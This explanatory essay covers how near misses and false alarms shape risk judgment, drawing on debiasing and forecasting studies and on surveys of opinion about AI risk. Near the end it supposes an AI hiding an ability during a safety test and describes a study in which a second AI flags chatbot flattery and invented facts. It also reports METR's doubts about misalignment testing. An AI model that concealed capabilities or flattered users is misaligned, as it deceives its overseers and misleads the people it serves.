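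METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the absence of detected problems is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. But METR did not find that the models were secretly dangerous.

### Has anyone tested the effect of past survival?

No published study appears to have tested whether surviving earlier dangers changes how people judge AI risk. The polls show how opinion changed while nothing catastrophic happened, but not what people would have thought if they had not lived through those years.

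In March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk at Harvard University, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares asked the same audience members before and after the event to choose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

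Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and the rest did not change it. The average rose most, by 12 points, among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

The audience was unusual in starting at 50%, since the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5%. About 180 people attended, and the results leave out half of them, possibly including some who were unimpressed and left early. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the evening. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The survey shows that an evening of argument can change what people say about AI risk, but it included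 no questions about past disasters, near misses or false alarms.

Researchers could test how past survival affects views of AI by reminding a random half of participants of a danger that passed, such as the Cuban missile crisis, before asking everyone about AI. Asking people what they had lived through would be less reliable, because people who worry about many things may also remember the Cold War as more frightening. A link between their memories and their fear of AI would therefore not show that one caused the other. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analysed a survey of 5,255 Americans and found that those who were more worried about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as more serious.

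## What helps people judge better after an escape or a false alarm?

Psychologists have tested many *debiasing* methods, which are meant to reduce systematic errors of judgment, but few of them on near misses or false alarms. How useful the rest are after such events depends largely on whether a remedy for one error also helps with another.

A remedy should make people more accurate, even when that means making them less worried. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) mentions some evidence that smokers overestimate the health risks of smoking. If so, telling smokers the true figures could lead some to smoke more. Health campaigners might prefer to leave that error uncorrected, but they would then be trying to persuade people rather than improve their judgment.

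Researchers can miss this difference if they only count how often people spot danger. Suppose a safety office reviews 100 missions that ended well, 10 of which were near misses.

| | Near misses flagged, out of 10 | Ordinary successes flagged, out of 90 | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any remedy | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| After a remedy that sharpens judgment | 8 | 9 | 47% |
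| After a remedy that only raises alarm | 8 | 40 | 17% |

Both remedies double the number of near misses the office catches. After the second, though, five out of six flags are wrong, and the staff are no better at telling a near miss from a success. The office might still prefer the second remedy to doing nothing, because overlooking a near miss can do far more harm than an unnecessary inquiry. But that remedy only changes the office's policy on when to investigate, which the office could have changed without any training.

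### Recognising a near miss

Dillon and Tinsley had found that people rated a lucky project manager about as highly as a successful one. Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) tried to correct this in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, using subtle cues about accountability, the importance of the project, and avoiding risk. In three studies, these cues led MBA students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically.

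The cue about avoiding risk is the hardest to count as debiasing, because it could make people judge any manager who took a risk more harshly, even if the risk was worth taking. A sense of accountability might instead prompt people to ask how the good result came about.

*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (Dillon, Tinsley, Madsen and Rogers, 2016) examined a database of anomaly reports from unmanned NASA missions. Reports of near misses were more common when the organisation put more emphasis on safety and when more was at stake. Engineers may have recognised near misses that they would otherwise have counted as successes. But costly missions may also get more inspections, and staff who hear a lot about safety may report more anomalies of every kind.

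The researchers therefore followed up in the laboratory, where both conditions made people more likely to distinguish near misses from successes. This result is better evidence of improved judgment than a rise in reports, because people who had only become more alarmed might rate both lower. The laboratory result does not show how long a message keeps working. Staff who read the same safety slogan every week may stop noticing it, as students did with the phone warnings.

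An organisation can rely less on people to recognise near misses by deciding in advance which events to record. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) describes near-miss management systems as important safety tools in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry. The international definition for aviation, quoted by Georgetown University, includes events that "could have affected the safety of operation", so somebody still has to judge what could have happened, usually after learning that nothing did. A fixed rule avoids this judgment. For example, a computer could log every pair of aircraft that pass within a set distance of each other. This would also capture incidents that pilots don't report for fear of punishment.

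Airlines had failed to improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger, so Madsen and colleagues advised them to report a wider range of events. According to Newswise, Madsen also suggested looking at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now accepts because they happen so often. This would counter the gradual lowering of standards that Vaughan described at NASA. However, wider reporting would give analysts more trivial reports to read, and they could overlook a serious one.

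In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, Robin Dillon-Merrill (the Dillon of the earlier experiments) warns that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make households prepare. For people who took an escape as proof of safety, the article recommends adding information about the harm that could have occurred. This seems likely to increase preparation, but it could do so just as much for families whose houses stand safely on a hill. It would count as debiasing only if it increased preparation more among families in real danger than among the others.

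### Making a rare event easier to see

A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found in two studies that people who were told the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people who were told the risk for one year.

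Since the information was equivalent, at least one group must have misjudged the danger, but the comparison does not show which. An experiment that offers flood insurance at two prices could help. Suppose the flood would do $50,000 of damage, so the average loss is $500 a year. A policy at $400 a year is a bargain, whether the buyer thinks about one year or 30, and a policy at $2,000 a year is a poor deal for anyone who could afford the repairs. If the 30-year figure leads people to buy the first policy but still refuse the second, it has improved their decisions, but if they buy both, it may only have frightened them.

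People could also experience a rare event in a simulation, as the students did when the virtual sweeping machine hit them. But a simulation with realistic odds would reassure most users, because someone who lives through 30 simulated years beside that river has a 74% chance of never seeing a flood. Small samples mislead people in the same way in real life. A better simulation would show 1,000 households over the same 30 years, about 260 of which would be flooded.

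Accurate information about rare events can also backfire. Seeing the odds may have drawn students back to the risky villages in a simulation, and students who saw a roughly 20% chance of freezing salted the roads less often than those who saw only a temperature.

People may know the odds of a flood and still misjudge how bad one would be. Siegrist and Gutscher (2008), in *Natural Hazards and Motivation for Mitigation Behavior*, compared people who had suffered severe flood losses with people who had not been through a flood. The second group strongly underestimated how bad a flood feels. Siegrist and Gutscher concluded that officials should help people imagine the emotional consequences as well as the technical ones. In slides published by CHR, a Rhine hydrology commission, Gutscher also recommends describing outcomes in ways that convey emotion.

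This approach has an advantage over simply frightening people because a leaflet can be checked against victims' own accounts. If victims say that losing family photographs hurt more than the repair bill, telling people this in a leaflet corrects a mistake, but making a flooded cellar sound like a bereavement exaggerates the harm. Checking a leaflet this way does not show that it works.

### Looking for the missing cases

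The on-screen reminder helped Enke's participants allow for missing numbers, but it appeared as they were making the decision. In real life, people have to remember for themselves that some cases are missing.

*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether people would do this without a reminder. Graduate business students in Paris spent 80 to 100 minutes on a detective game about three biases, including *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. In a separate class, the students had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race or withdraw. Nobody told them the exercise was related to the game, and some had not yet played it.

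The exercise copied the Challenger decision. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and from this graph alone temperature did not seem to matter. A second graph showed the races without a failure. Students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

Racing was the wrong choice, but 58.8% of students who had played the debiasing game still chose it, compared with 72.2% of those who had not yet played. The accepted manuscript of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describes this as a 29% reduction, while the journal's abstract gives 19%, which matches the two shares. The effect was not detectably weaker among students who had played at least 43 days earlier.

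Students picked their own training sessions, so more careful students might have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues checked this by comparing students who played within a day before or after the exercise. The gap was even larger, at 50% against 86%, though that comparison included only 50 students.

It is less clear that the training taught students to look for missing cases. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing, but not detectably more against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature in their written answers. They were also less confident in their choices. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the training's effect. But withdrawing was the right answer for everyone, so a student who had only become more cautious would also have scored well. A second exercise, in which the full data showed that racing was safe, would show whether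 trained students reasoned better or were only more cautious.

### Practice at forecasting

Forecasting tournaments avoid that problem, because a forecaster who exaggerates every danger gets a bad score. From 2011 to 2015, American intelligence agencies sponsored a series of these tournaments on questions such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none. The training took less than an hour and covered how to start from a group of similar past cases, update on new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases.

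Trained forecasters scored between 6% and 12% better than untrained forecasters in each of the four years, and they kept their lead through the end of each nine-month tournament. Training also reduced overconfidence. In the first year, it lowered the average penalty from 0.42 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For yes-or-no questions, that is like giving the outcome that occurred a 56% chance each time instead of 54%. The gain was small, but the training took little effort.

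Experience alone did not improve accuracy. Volunteers who returned for another year without training did no better than untrained newcomers. People who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate, and in some years more frequent revision explained part of the benefit of training.

When trained forecasters reported which principle they had used, those who mentioned comparing the question with similar cases tended to be more accurate. But they chose when to do this, and it may have been easier on questions where they would have done well anyway. Training people to make such comparisons also does not settle which cases to use. Chang and colleagues illustrate the principle with the American judgment, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 17% of countries in the Middle East had such weapons. To reach 95% confidence, an analyst who started from that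 figure would have needed evidence about 90 times as likely if Iraq had the weapons as if it did not. An analyst who considered only countries that had used chemical weapons before, as Iraq had, would have started much higher.

The team that ran this experiment won the tournament. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit the win to the training, teamwork, prediction markets, special teams of the best forecasters, and a better formula for combining estimates. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), Mellers and colleagues report that the best forecasters were also more open-minded, thought for longer and treated forecasting as a skill that needs practice. An organisation can adopt the training more easily than it can recruit such forecasters.

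### How long the gains last and how far they carry

Morewedge and colleagues tested how long the benefits of a single training session last. They recruited more than 500 people in Pittsburgh for two experiments, each covering three biases. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or spent about an hour playing a game in which they made biased choices, received personal feedback and practised.

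| Experiment and training | Fall in bias score straight afterwards | Fall at the later test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First, video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second, game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second, video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

The game also reduced confirmation bias on kinds of problem it had not covered. There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly, but that would not explain why the game helped more than the video. Just after training, people who had played the game were better at avoiding the biases than those who had watched the video, but worse at recognising and naming them.

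Most training has a smaller effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. The average benefit was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would put a typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. The reviewers rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and found some sign that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

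There is even less evidence that training changes decisions outside the classroom. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 studies that measured effects at least two weeks after training, and only one that tested whether people used the training in a realistic setting without knowing they were being tested. They judged the evidence insufficient to show that such training substantially improves real decisions.

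Longer courses may work better. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared students in a semester-long critical thinking class with students in other philosophy classes, 397 in all. The class taught five rules and gave students months of practice at spotting where each applied. On four of the rules, the benefit was more than 0.8 of a standard deviation and lasted at least 16 months. But students chose their own classes, so those in the critical thinking class may have been keener to learn such rules.

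The fifth rule, the most relevant to judging a long quiet spell, is to avoid the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result due. If a river has a 1% chance of flooding each year, regardless of past years, someone who knows this commits the fallacy by thinking that 80 years without a flood make one more likely next year. The class did not reduce this error, so a course that reduces one error about probability may not reduce another.

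*Mitigating Cognitive Bias* notes that few studies compare training, reminders and new procedures with each other, so organisations have little evidence for choosing between them.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Practice with feedback seems important to the more successful training, and people cannot get feedback on a disaster that has never happened. Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters give well-calibrated chances of rain, which they can check the next day, but are overconfident when answering general knowledge questions.

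In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave 40 minutes of training, including the racing exercise, to a group of master's students and to more than half of the people who assess national risks for one European government. Confirmation bias fell in both groups, on questions about floods, nuclear safety and terrorism as well as on everyday ones. The analysts still gave the biased answer more than a third of the time. Nobody tested whether their risk estimates became more accurate, and for the rarest disasters that might take centuries to find out.

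People can agree in advance on what would count as a warning sign. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain kind of AI is dangerous. They estimate that developers have an 80% chance of catching it hiding an ability during a safety test within two years if it is dangerous, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Their estimate that it is dangerous should then rise to 63% if developers catch it in that time, and fall to 10% if they don't.

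The two new estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, still average 30%. This gives a check for remedies that only raise alarm. Anyone who expects to be more worried whatever happens should already be more worried, and the same applies to expecting to be calmer. Writing the figures down makes it harder to dismiss the sign later because no one was hurt, or to treat unrelated mishaps as confirmation.

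The sign also has to be much more likely under one view than the other. If it had a 70% chance of appearing even with a harmless AI, seeing it would raise the estimate only from 30% to 33%. People who disagree about AI may also disagree about these chances, but they can argue about them before they know the result.

Tournaments can then test rival views on many such events at once. Tetlock and colleagues describe them as a level playing field for finding out whose estimates are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 separate AI incidents a 30% chance of happening within a year, and another gives each 10%. If six happen, that result is about 22 times as likely under the first forecaster's estimates as under the second's. If only two happen, it is about 10 times as likely under the second's. One year can therefore give strong evidence about which forecaster is more accurate,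 whereas four years without extinction gave very little evidence about whether the specialists or the generalists in the 2022 tournament were more accurate.

Those odds hold only if the incidents are independent. If a single advance in AI could cause several of them, the result is weaker evidence. A good score is also little evidence of good judgment about catastrophe unless the incidents are steps towards one. The most accurate short-term forecasters may still disagree about the larger danger, as the Forecasting Research Institute's early results suggest.

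In a recent trial on the everyday risks of AI, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (*Safety Nudges*, 2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool for two weeks. After each reply, a second AI system checked the conversation for problems such as flattery, invented facts and unjustified confidence, and the tool showed a small flag if the system found any. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour did not clearly change.

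Greater awareness does not guarantee better judgment, because users could become suspicious of sound answers as well as bad ones. The researchers could test this by removing the flags at the end of the two weeks, showing users a mix of reliable and unreliable replies, and counting how many of each they trusted.
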